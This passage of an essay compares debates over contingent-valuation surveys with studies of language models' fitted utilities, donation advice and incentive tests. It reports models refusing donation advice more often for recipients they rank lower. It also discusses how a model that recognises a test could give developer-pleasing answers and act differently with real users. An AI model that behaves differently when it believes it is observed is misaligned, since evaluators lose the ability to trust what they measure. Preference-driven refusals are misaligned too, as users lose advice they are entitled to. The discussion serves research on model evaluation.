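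Dividing Alaska's $2.8 billion estimate by 1.35 gives about $2.1 billion, and dividing it by 2.6 gives about $1.1 billion. Neither figure is a reliable correction, since a ratio found with goods that people could buy on the spot may not hold for escort ships in Prince William Sound. But even the lower figure is more than 280 times the $3.8 million recreation estimate, so hypothetical bias of this size would not explain the gap between the two estimates.

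Richard Carson and Theodore Groves (2007), in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, argued that economists had been lumping together two kinds of survey. A survey is consequential if respondents think their answers might affect what happens and care about the result. Suppose a "yes" vote raises the chance of a programme going ahead by δ, and everyone must pay a tax t if it does. The expected gain from voting yes is then

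δ × [v(y − t, q₁) − v(y, q₀)].

The bracket is positive only if the programme is worth more to the household than t, so the household has a reason to vote honestly as long as δ is above zero, however small. If δ is zero, the whole expression is zero and neither answer has an advantage, so we can't use economic theory to predict what people will say.

People may answer dishonestly even when their answers have consequences. If a survey asks about a voluntary donation, a "yes" may encourage a charity to start collecting, and the respondent can still give nothing later. Carson and Groves would expect people to promise too much in that case. Their argument favours a single vote on a compulsory payment, the format of the Alaska survey's first question.

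*Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?* (Cummings, Elliott and colleagues, 1997) found more support in hypothetical votes than in real ones. Carson and Groves's account predicts this gap, because the hypothetical voters knew that nothing depended on their answers. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and John List, 2014) tested the account in a field experiment that varied the chance of a vote being binding. People voted much the same way whether the vote was certain to count or only had some chance of counting, but they voted differently when it had no chance.

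Robert Johnston's *Is Hypothetical Bias Universal?* (2006) compared survey answers about a public water supply for a Rhode Island village with the results of a binding referendum on it, and found no significant difference. That is good evidence for the referendum format, although villagers know far more about their own water than most Americans know about oil tankers in Alaska. The theory also assumes that respondents have a value to report, which Diamond and Hausman doubted.

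### Free answers, scenarios and advice

Mazeika and colleagues tried to get beyond forced choices by asking language models open-ended questions, such as which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. They then checked whether the model had named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The share of matching answers rose with model size and exceeded 60 percent for the largest models. The researchers concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

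With ten paintings to choose from, a random answer would match only 10 percent of the time, so 60 percent is a strong result. The rankings are therefore unlikely to come merely from having to reply with "A" or "B". But the choice was hypothetical, and the model gave up nothing by naming a painting. A model that favoured the most famous painting would also pass, because fame could decide both its forced choices and its free answer. The test compares two ways of asking, so it is evidence of convergent validity.

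The same problem affects studies that use the term "revealed preference" for answers about more detailed scenarios. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, first asked models whether they endorsed a general principle, using ten paraphrases of each question. They then gave the models specific cases and measured how much the share of answers that followed the principle changed. If a model endorses a principle in nine paraphrases out of ten but follows it in half of the cases, the deviation is 0.4. Over 23 general questions, the average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed itself completely.

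Some of these reversals aren't contradictions. One general question asks whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who must choose between a woman with a higher income and a more attractive one. A model can consistently answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the income. A more telling pair asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, then has the model complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". But there is no neutral option, so only a pattern across many occupations would show a stereotype. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the field's heavy reliance on binary forced choices.

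In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. They used the answers to rank the recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the models for advice or help. The figures below are rank correlations.

| What the model did | Link with its stated preferences |
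|---|---|
| Advised a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Divided $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refused to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answered reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, slightly less in one, no link in two |
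| Carried out complex tasks with tools | No significant link |

Advice is a large part of what chatbots are for, so it counts as behaviour in a way that a survey vote does not. The stated rankings predicted the models' advice very well, which is good evidence of criterion validity for that use. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The second prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which, as Slama and colleagues note, may have given models permission to apply their own preferences.

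The refusals are more interesting because the models weren't asked to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. But the link between stated values and what the models do weakens as the task moves away from choosing between recipients, and it mostly disappears when the measure is how well the model does its work.

### Offering models what they prefer

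*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman in June 2026, is the most direct test of whether fitted utilities motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the usual forced choices with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes covered four domains, three about saving members of different religions, nationalities or animal species and one about political policies. Utilities fitted to most of the choices predicted the held-out ones with an average accuracy of 0.944, and no model scored below 0.889 in any domain.

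The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The two outcomes could differ in who would be saved and how many.

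Three other language models judged the resulting pairs of texts without being told what had been offered. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner.

In *do llms have desires*, a post about the study, Ackerman explains that the two researchers first told models to give their absolute best effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Scores did not improve, and an incentive can't improve performance on a task where the model already does as well as it can. They chose writing because it left room for improvement, as the comparisons in the table show. The comparisons exclude ties, so 50 percent means no effect.

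| Text expected to differ | Compared with | How often it won | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome on offer | Less-preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Preferred outcome on offer | Care at a children's hospital, the same for every model | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| Model described as "world-class" | Model described as "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
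| Harmful outcome on offer | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

Models did not produce reliably better work for outcomes they preferred in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but they did in 25 of them when told directly to try harder. Counting the ties, even the top of the first interval would mean the preferred outcome won only about 3 percentage points more often than it lost. A larger difference in utility didn't reliably help either, and models wrote no better with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing the essays made no difference.

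Zhou and Ackerman also report null results on several standard tests. Models solved 57.7 percent of a set of programming problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 percent when offered a less-preferred one and 57.3 percent when offered none. These figures add little evidence, since Ackerman had found that encouragement didn't raise scores on the same test.

The results for harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion that preferences have no effect on the work. Models wrote worse when winning would fund something like a biological weapon, even with outright refusals excluded. Zhou and Ackerman treat the drop as a response to a cue, because they chose these outcomes for their general harmfulness rather than from any model's ranking. But a model would presumably rank a biological weapon near the bottom if asked.

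There is a hint of the same thing in the ordinary comparisons. In the 10 percent of pairs with the largest utility differences, the preferred side won 57.3 percent of the time. Ackerman traces this to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion. In the other domains, even the least-preferred outcome was a good deed, such as saving one Norwegian from a terminal illness. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a better outcome doesn't make these models try harder, but weaker evidence that a bad outcome never makes them hold back.

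Quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task leading to a donation depends on who will receive it. A model could give up sooner on a cause it ranks low without writing any worse. Zhou and Ackerman also left the most capable models of 2026 out of the seven-model incentive study because of the cost.

### Why predicting more answers is not enough

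Held-out choices are further answers to the same kind of question, so an accuracy of 94 percent on them shows that the fitted utilities describe a model's answers well, but not that the utilities are real. Criterion validity requires comparing the utilities with something other than answers.

In the invented town, the median household says it would pay $40. If everyone there states exactly twice what they would really pay, the true median is $20. An economist could still fit the logit curve to 90% of the votes and predict the other 10% very well, but the predictions would be just as accurate if the same votes were honest. To detect the overstatement, the economist would have to see what households pay when they get a real tax bill.

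For a language model, let u be the fitted utility of an outcome, and suppose that the quality of its writing depends on the outcome it has been offered:

quality = c + w × u.

Here c is the quality of the model's ordinary work and w is how strongly the utility motivates the model. The forced choices determine u but contain no information about w, so a model with w = 0 and one with a large w could give identical answers and have the same held-out accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman estimated something close to w when they measured how the share of wins changed with the gap in utility. The share rose by 0.7 percentage points for each unit of the gap, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2.

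Some held-out choices are also easy. The models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer, so comparing the numbers is nearly enough to get many of these choices right. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.921, for the policies, which contain no such numbers. The average accuracy of 0.944 therefore overstates how precisely the utilities capture contested preferences, such as those between nationalities, even if the utilities are taken only to describe the models' answers.

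### Generous in a questionnaire, selfish in a game

Economists often measure generosity by asking people to divide money between themselves and someone else. The results help predict how those people behave when real money is at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 paper by Axel Abels and two colleagues, tests whether this also holds for language models. The researchers gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) fifteen sets of choices about money and the environment. The models also played three games in which self-interest can conflict with the interests of a partner or the environment.

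One of these is a public goods game. Each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. In an invented version, a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player who gives it and pays 0.8 to the partner. The player loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.8. If the player gives the partner's earnings a share θ of the weight and its own earnings the rest, each contributed token is worth

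−0.6 × (1 − θ) + 0.8 × θ.

This is +0.1 at θ = 0.5, so the player should contribute everything, and −0.6 at θ = 0, so the player should contribute nothing.

In the questionnaires, all three models weighted the two players' money about equally (θ near 0.5). In every game, their estimated θ was close to zero. Their concern for the environment was also lower in the games, and it almost vanished in the one where players share a resource that can run out. The gap can't be due only to poor planning, because it remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

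Yet estimates from one game predicted choices in the others fairly well, and estimates from different games usually agreed with one another better than with the questionnaires. So the games picked up something stable about these models that the questionnaires did not, which counts against the idea that the models have no consistent tendencies.

The gap remained even when the prompt told models what to value. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.95 out of 1 in the questionnaires and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

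The games do not establish what the models really value. The partner followed a fixed rule that the prompt disclosed, and a model has little reason to be generous to a script. A model may also take the word "tokens" as a sign that it should win as many as possible, much as it chooses differently for a vlog than for a news article. Neither setting involved real money, so Abels and colleagues compared two hypothetical tasks, although the games are closer to the work of an agent that must deal with other agents.

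### What could count as a consequence for a model?

A language model will never have to pay a tax, and answering a user doesn't change its parameters. During training, developers do adjust the model towards answers that score well, but this rewards it for saying what the developers want. That leaves the possibility that a model acts to bring about an effect in the world, such as a donation or a life saved, but whether models do this is the question at issue.

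Carson and Groves's expression shows why a null result is hard to interpret. In the writing competition, the expected gain from extra effort is roughly

(increase in the chance of winning) × (chance that the prize is real) × (value of the prize to the model).

If any of the three factors is zero, effort is pointless. The results for direct instructions show that the models could write better, so the first factor was probably not zero. The remaining explanations are that the models did not care about the prize or did not believe in it.

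One commenter on Ackerman's post thought a model could probably tell that the scenario was fake. Ackerman gave two reasons to doubt that this explains the result. First, harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing. Second, when models reasoned before writing, their reasoning seldom showed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. The first reason is weaker. A model trained to avoid helping with weapons may write badly about them even in an obvious fiction, so its reaction to a harmful prize is poor evidence that it believed in the prize. The second reason is better, but written reasoning may omit some of what influences a model, and two other language models assessed the reasoning.

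A model that recognises a test can also mislead researchers in the opposite direction. Asked to choose between the lives of Nigerians and Americans, it may give the answer it expects its developers to approve of, then show a different preference when it sorts charity applications for a real user. Recognising the test would hide a real motive in the writing study, whereas it could hide a real bias in a questionnaire about fairness. Ackerman doubted that his models were sophisticated enough for deliberate deception but expected the problem to grow.

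It is hard to make the consequences more realistic without changing the good being valued. Another commenter suggested a student who needs to pass a class to have a career saving giant pandas. That request is believable, but the good is now one person's career instead of a panda. Ackerman replied that a prompt also mustn't reveal what the researchers hope to see, because models will pick up on it.

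The field experiment by Carson, Groves and List suggests a better design. A researcher could give a model control of a small real fund and tell it, in different conversations, that its decision has a 0, 1, 50 or 100 percent chance of being carried out. The researcher would then make the payments at those rates. If the model chose differently only at 0 percent, its hypothetical answers would be a poor guide to its real ones, but answers given with even a small chance of payment might be good enough.

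If the model's choices were the same at every stated chance of payment, either its hypothetical answers are reliable or it ignores those chances. To tell which, the researcher could add a drawback that matters for the model's assigned task, such as a longer route to finishing it, and check whether the model accepts the drawback more often as the chance of payment rises.

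## Whether some number is better than no number

A court or government agency has to make a decision even without a good estimate, so showing that survey answers are unreliable doesn't settle what to do with them. Diamond and Hausman asked in the title of their 1994 article whether some number is better than no number, and answered no. They thought respondents had no preferences to report, and concluded that contingent valuation was unsuitable both for assessing damages and for cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's gains and losses in money.

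US agencies were already using contingent valuation, as the Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* complained at about the same time. The Department of the Interior had allowed it since 1986 for damage claims under Superfund, the law on hazardous waste sites. In January 1994, NOAA proposed using it for oil spills, and the Environmental Protection Agency had begun using it to estimate the benefits of its regulations.

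### What leaving the value out amounts to

Carson replies that an analyst who leaves a value out has still chosen one. Omitting the loss of a wild river from a cost-benefit analysis of a dam gives the same total as valuing the river at zero, while forbidding the dam outright amounts to giving the river unlimited value. He sees contingent valuation as a way to rely less on these extremes. He also points out that most estimates are used in cost-benefit work, not lawsuits. One such survey asked Pennsylvania households what they would pay for more imprisonment of serious juvenile offenders, compared with rehabilitation.

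Diamond and Hausman answered the claim that some number is better than none by arguing that Congress would decide in either case, so the only choice was whether it did so with or without a contingent valuation study. Legislators can protect a river without a dollar value for it, and they often have. The argument is much weaker for a court, because a judge who awards damages has to name a sum, and if passive use has no figure, the polluter pays nothing for it. For an agency that must show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, the argument is weaker than for Congress but stronger than for a court.

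Fairness is another argument for leaving values out. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* object that survey values for the existence of a place are not comparable with the usual measures of its use. Logging has social benefits beyond the price and quantity of the timber, such as the survival of a town, so an analyst who counts feelings about the forest but only sales for the sawmill biases the comparison against logging. But that is a reason to ask about the town as well, not to value the forest at zero.

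Decision-makers can also choose without estimating the missing value. *Natural Resource Damages*, an article on the *Ohio* ruling, describes a proposal from a 1975 economics text to ask how large that value would have to be to change the decision. If a ski resort would bring $10 million and the measurable benefits of leaving the area wild come to $3 million, they would ask whether the unmeasured benefits are worth at least $7 million.

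If the resort would bring $7 million, the break-even value is about 8 cents for each of 90 million households. A survey that put the average at $10 would have to overstate the true value more than a hundredfold before the resort became the better choice, and even a harsh critic might accept that it doesn't. If the resort would bring $800 million, the break-even value would be nearly $9 a household, and the same survey would be almost useless. The closer the decision, the more accurate the number has to be. The break-even method can't help a court set damages, though, because the court needs an amount.

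### The argument in 2012

The *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which had published the 1994 article, returned to contingent valuation after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill. In *From Exxon to BP*, Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) reviewed the research published between that spill and the earlier *Exxon Valdez* spill. In the staff-paper version, Catherine Kling considers whether stated values are reliable enough for policy analysis or litigation, and offers a framework for judging this from theory, experiments and clearer criteria of validity. She later co-wrote the water-quality test of language models.

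Two decades of largely government-funded research had meanwhile convinced Hausman that the method was hopeless. He recalls that Diamond already thought so in 1994, when he himself thought it only dubious. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman names three problems that he thinks remain: people overstate what they would pay, their answers depend heavily on whether they are paying or being paid, and embedding persists.

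To test for embedding, he imagines an adding-up test on Prince William Sound and an invented "Prince Andrew Sound". He predicts that all three groups would offer about the same amount, so their answers would fail the test badly. He says he would reconsider his view of the method's progress if surveys routinely passed such tests.

Carson doubts that it is reasonable to demand that survey values add up. Ian Bateman and colleagues ran an adding-up test with students on coffee and pizza, which the students bought all the time, and they failed it. Students presumably do have preferences about pizza, so failing the test is weaker evidence that people lack preferences. The result does less to show that survey values are fit to use. A pizzeria doesn't need its customers' valuations to add up, because each customer pays for what she orders, but an agency that adds survey values together relies on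 the sum.

The gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept to lose it is a problem even if every respondent is honest. Suppose the average household would pay $30 to save a lake but would want $150 to accept its loss, and saving it costs $60 per household. The project fails by the first figure and passes by the second. Carson replies that theory predicts a large gap for public goods with few substitutes, and that the gap is about as large in market-based tests. So the gap doesn't prove that the surveys are bad. To choose between the figures, an agency still has to decide whether the public already owns the lake, which it can't learn from a survey.

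Carson has better evidence on whether surveys overstate value. He and his colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey estimates and estimates from behaviour. On average, the survey estimate was 89 percent of the behavioural one, with a 95 percent interval from 81 to 96 percent. He concedes that publication has distorted this literature. Published studies tend to find either close agreement or an enormous discrepancy, which suggests that economists on each side have selected results that support their position. The comparisons also cover only goods that people use, where surveys are least needed.

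Hausman complains that whenever a study fails, defenders call it an example of poor practice and wait for the next one. The complaint is fair if they judge quality only after seeing the results. But Carson lists things a reader can check independently of the final estimate, including how much testing went into the questionnaire and whether respondents had reason to think the policy and the payment were real.

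Hausman and Carson did not move closer to agreement. Hausman would give the surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" until their old problems are solved. Carson thinks this would value the public's concern at zero, which is never likely to be right. Whitehead (2013), announcing a reply to Hausman, claimed only that the debate was still open.

### Experts, restoration costs and juries

Hausman would have expert agencies and Congress evaluate specific projects. At most, he thinks, a contingent valuation survey is an opinion poll about the environment in general. Lusk (2012), in *How reliable are surveys of public opinion and preference*, objects that experts choose their fields because they find certain issues important, so their values are unlikely to match the public's. The OECD also calls Hausman's defence of experts controversial. Lusk's point is strong on one half of the problem.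 Biologists know better than anyone how many otters an oil spill killed, but their training gives them no special authority on how much a household in Ohio should give up to prevent it. (Lusk isn't satisfied with surveys either, because they give people no chance to learn and revise. He would rather economists invented new mechanisms that imitate what markets do well.)

For environmental damage, Hausman also recommends habitat equivalency analysis, in which trustees work out what spending would restore the environment instead of asking people about their feelings. Carson accepts this method for small injuries where the restoration is nearby and similar in kind. For large ones, he argues, it is not directly tied to public welfare, and in an extreme case would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska.

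Governments that cannot afford a new survey often borrow values from studies of similar places, a practice called benefit transfer. The economist Pannell expects these values to be rough but still thinks they are much better than nothing. But the borrowed values still come from surveys, so anyone who accepts Hausman's case against the original figures has no reason to accept the borrowed ones. The Productivity Commission's *Environmental Policy Analysis*, a staff paper from an Australian government advisory body, takes a middle position. It finds that estimates for goods without a market can make a valuable contribution "if handled effectively", and notes that Australia has made little use of them.

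Munro (2007), in *When is some number really better than no number?*, turned the choice of method into a calculation. He compared contingent valuation with methods that deliberately estimate only part of a value, and with citizens' juries, small groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate before they answer. His measure is the mean square error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. For an estimate that is too high or too low by b on average and scatters around its own average with standard deviation s,

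mean square error = b² + s².

Leaving a value V out of the analysis amounts to estimating it as zero, which gives a squared error of V². A survey with bias b and standard deviation s is therefore better than nothing if b² + s² is less than V². An estimate that is always double the true value is as wrong as zero. Experiments on hypothetical bias have found overstatement by a median factor of 1.35, and a survey with that bias and no other faults would be much more accurate than zero. With the mean factor of about 2.6, it would be less accurate than zero unless the analyst knew about the overstatement and corrected for it.

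In the invented case below, the true average value is $30 per household, and values vary between households with a standard deviation of $60. The scatter comes from the wording of the question and from chance in who takes part. The last column is the root mean square error.

| Method | Average error | Scatter from wording | Scatter from who takes part | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the value out | $30 too low | None | None | $30 |
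| Survey of 1,000, wording matters somewhat | $15 too high | $20 | $2 | $25 |
| Survey of 1,000, wording matters a lot | $15 too high | $30 | $2 | $34 |
| Citizens' jury of 12 | $15 too high | $10 | $17 | $25 |
| Method that captures $12 of the value exactly | $18 too low | None | None | $18 |

A jury of twelve represents the public poorly, but it can still do better than a large survey if deliberation makes jurors less sensitive to wording. Munro's simulations likewise suggest that juries may do better when framing effects are significant. The partial method does best here because it captures 40 percent of the value. But the $3.8 million recreation estimate for the *Exxon Valdez* spill was only about 0.14 percent of Alaska's figure, so if Alaska's figure was roughly right, that partial estimate was hardly better than zero.

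The calculation assumes a true V exists. Diamond and Hausman denied this for most passive-use values, and if they were right, an estimate has nothing to approximate. Munro's approach therefore helps only those who already think that surveys measure something, even if badly.

### Five uses for a model's utilities

Utilities fitted to language models raise the same difficulty, but again the accuracy needed depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether a model ranks saving lives above winning money needs much less accuracy than a journalist who wants to print how many American lives the model would give up for one Japanese life.

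| Use | What the number needs | Does the evidence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking outcomes | Stable order | Yes for outcomes far apart, often not for close ones |
| Comparing versions of one model | Stable direction of the change, under identical prompts | Probably for large changes |
| Detecting bias between groups | Stable direction | Partly, and from few cases |
| Publishing a trade-off rate | Stable ratio | No |
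| Setting a training target | Prediction of acts | For advice, but not for effort or play in games |

When Trhlik and colleagues moved models between writing tasks, the overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed. The ranking of outcomes about human life also held for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it shifted a great deal for Qwen3 30B. A ranking of close outcomes therefore needs checking for the particular model, even when the ranking of the whole list is stable.

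**Comparing versions of one model.** A faulty instrument can still detect change if its fault stays constant, as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows whether someone has lost weight. But the fault may differ between versions of a model, as position habits do when models get larger. In the earlier invented example, a strong position habit made a real preference of 0.5 look like 0.08. If a new version lost the habit and kept the preference, the fitted difference would rise about sixfold although the model's values were the same. An analyst can catch this by publishing the answers for each order separately. Some changes are large enough that this check matters less, such as the drop from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 Terra in how often OpenAI's models approved a $3,000 water tax.

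Detecting bias between groups depends mainly on whether the exchange rate is above or below one. As a rough allowance for error, suppose that a rate measured in one context could be 2.47 times higher or lower in another. Trhlik and colleagues found this to be the typical shift between contexts, although they measured ratios of utilities, not exchange rates between lives.

| Measured rate | Divided by 2.47 | Multiplied by 2.47 | Same group favoured throughout? |
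|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 4 | About 25 | Yes |
| 1.5 | About 0.6 | About 3.7 | No |

A rate of 10 is a poor estimate of the ratio, since anything from 4 to 25 is possible, but it is decent evidence of which group the model favours. A rate of 1.5 establishes neither the ratio nor the favoured group. Allowing for a factor of 2.5 in either direction is generous, but even with 1.55, the typical factor between two contexts, a rate of 1.5 becomes a range from 0.97 to 2.3, which just includes equality. However, these factors are medians, and half of all pairs move more.

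Stating what happens to both groups moved GPT-4o's exchange rates by more than this allowance. The reworded rates, 1.7 for nationality and 1.4 for religion, are low enough that a change of writing task could reverse them. An auditor who wants only the direction can also report how often the model picks each group when the numbers are equal. This avoids the exchange rate, which is inflated when the model responds weakly to differences in number. If the model picks one group much more often, that is a good reason to run a direct test, such as giving it the same aid application with only the nationality changed.

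Publishing a trade-off rate requires the ratio itself, and that ratio changed when researchers changed the wording or let the model reason first. A single figure such as "ten to one" therefore implies a precision that nobody has demonstrated. A researcher could still publish a range, together with the wordings, contexts and slopes behind it.

A developer might use fitted utilities as a training target, for example by training a model until its fitted rate between nationalities is one. The model might then treat people more equally, or it might only have learned how to answer that kind of questionnaire. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the models did so in questionnaires but much less in a game with a shared resource. Those models were given an instruction and no extra training, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. The evidence is much better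 for advice, which stated preferences predicted closely. But a developer who can observe the advice could train on it directly, without using the utilities.

### What it costs to have no number for a model

Carson's reply to Diamond and Hausman has less force for language models than for oil spills, because no court needs a model's utilities. If Alaska had gone to trial without a figure for passive use, the public might have recovered almost nothing for it. But a developer can release a chatbot, and a government can regulate it, without anyone having published the model's exchange rate between Nigerian and American lives.

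The argument that some number is better than no number still has some force here. A company that lets a model screen applications and never looks for bias is acting as if the bias were zero, just as an agency that leaves out the value of a wild river treats that value as zero. But the company can look for bias directly by watching the model screen applications, and Alaska's economists had no comparable alternative. Fitted utilities are most useful to the company as an inexpensive way to decide which of thousands of possible biases to test for.

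The two kinds of number also differ in political standing. In a democracy, what people would pay for a clean coast is itself a reason for the government to protect it, which is why Lusk objected to replacing the public with experts. A model isn't a taxpayer or a voter, so its utilities are only facts about a product, and if they are wrong, the harm is that people misunderstand the product.

Researchers can repeat and vary questions more easily with models than with people. The Alaska interviews took about 700 hours for about a thousand households, while Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 600,000 choices from five models. But asking the same question a thousand times removes only random error, so researchers also have to vary the wording to reduce the error that comes from it.

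The rate of 1.5 is 0.41 above equality on a natural-log scale. If a typical change of wording doubles or halves the rate, the standard deviation between wordings is 0.69. A result from one wording is then only about 0.6 standard errors from equality, however often the researcher repeats that wording, which is too little to establish the direction. Averaging over 25 independently chosen wordings reduces the standard error to 0.69/√25, or 0.14. The same rate is then nearly three standard errors from equality, so its direction is fairly secure.

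The researcher has to fix the list of wordings in advance to avoid searching for ones that produce a striking result. The wordings should also resemble the tasks the model will do, since an average over 25 questionnaires describes how it answers questionnaires. Adding more wordings won't remove a fault that they all share. If every version is hypothetical and demands an immediate one-letter answer, the average will be precise but may poorly predict what the model does when it has time to reason and its choice has consequences.
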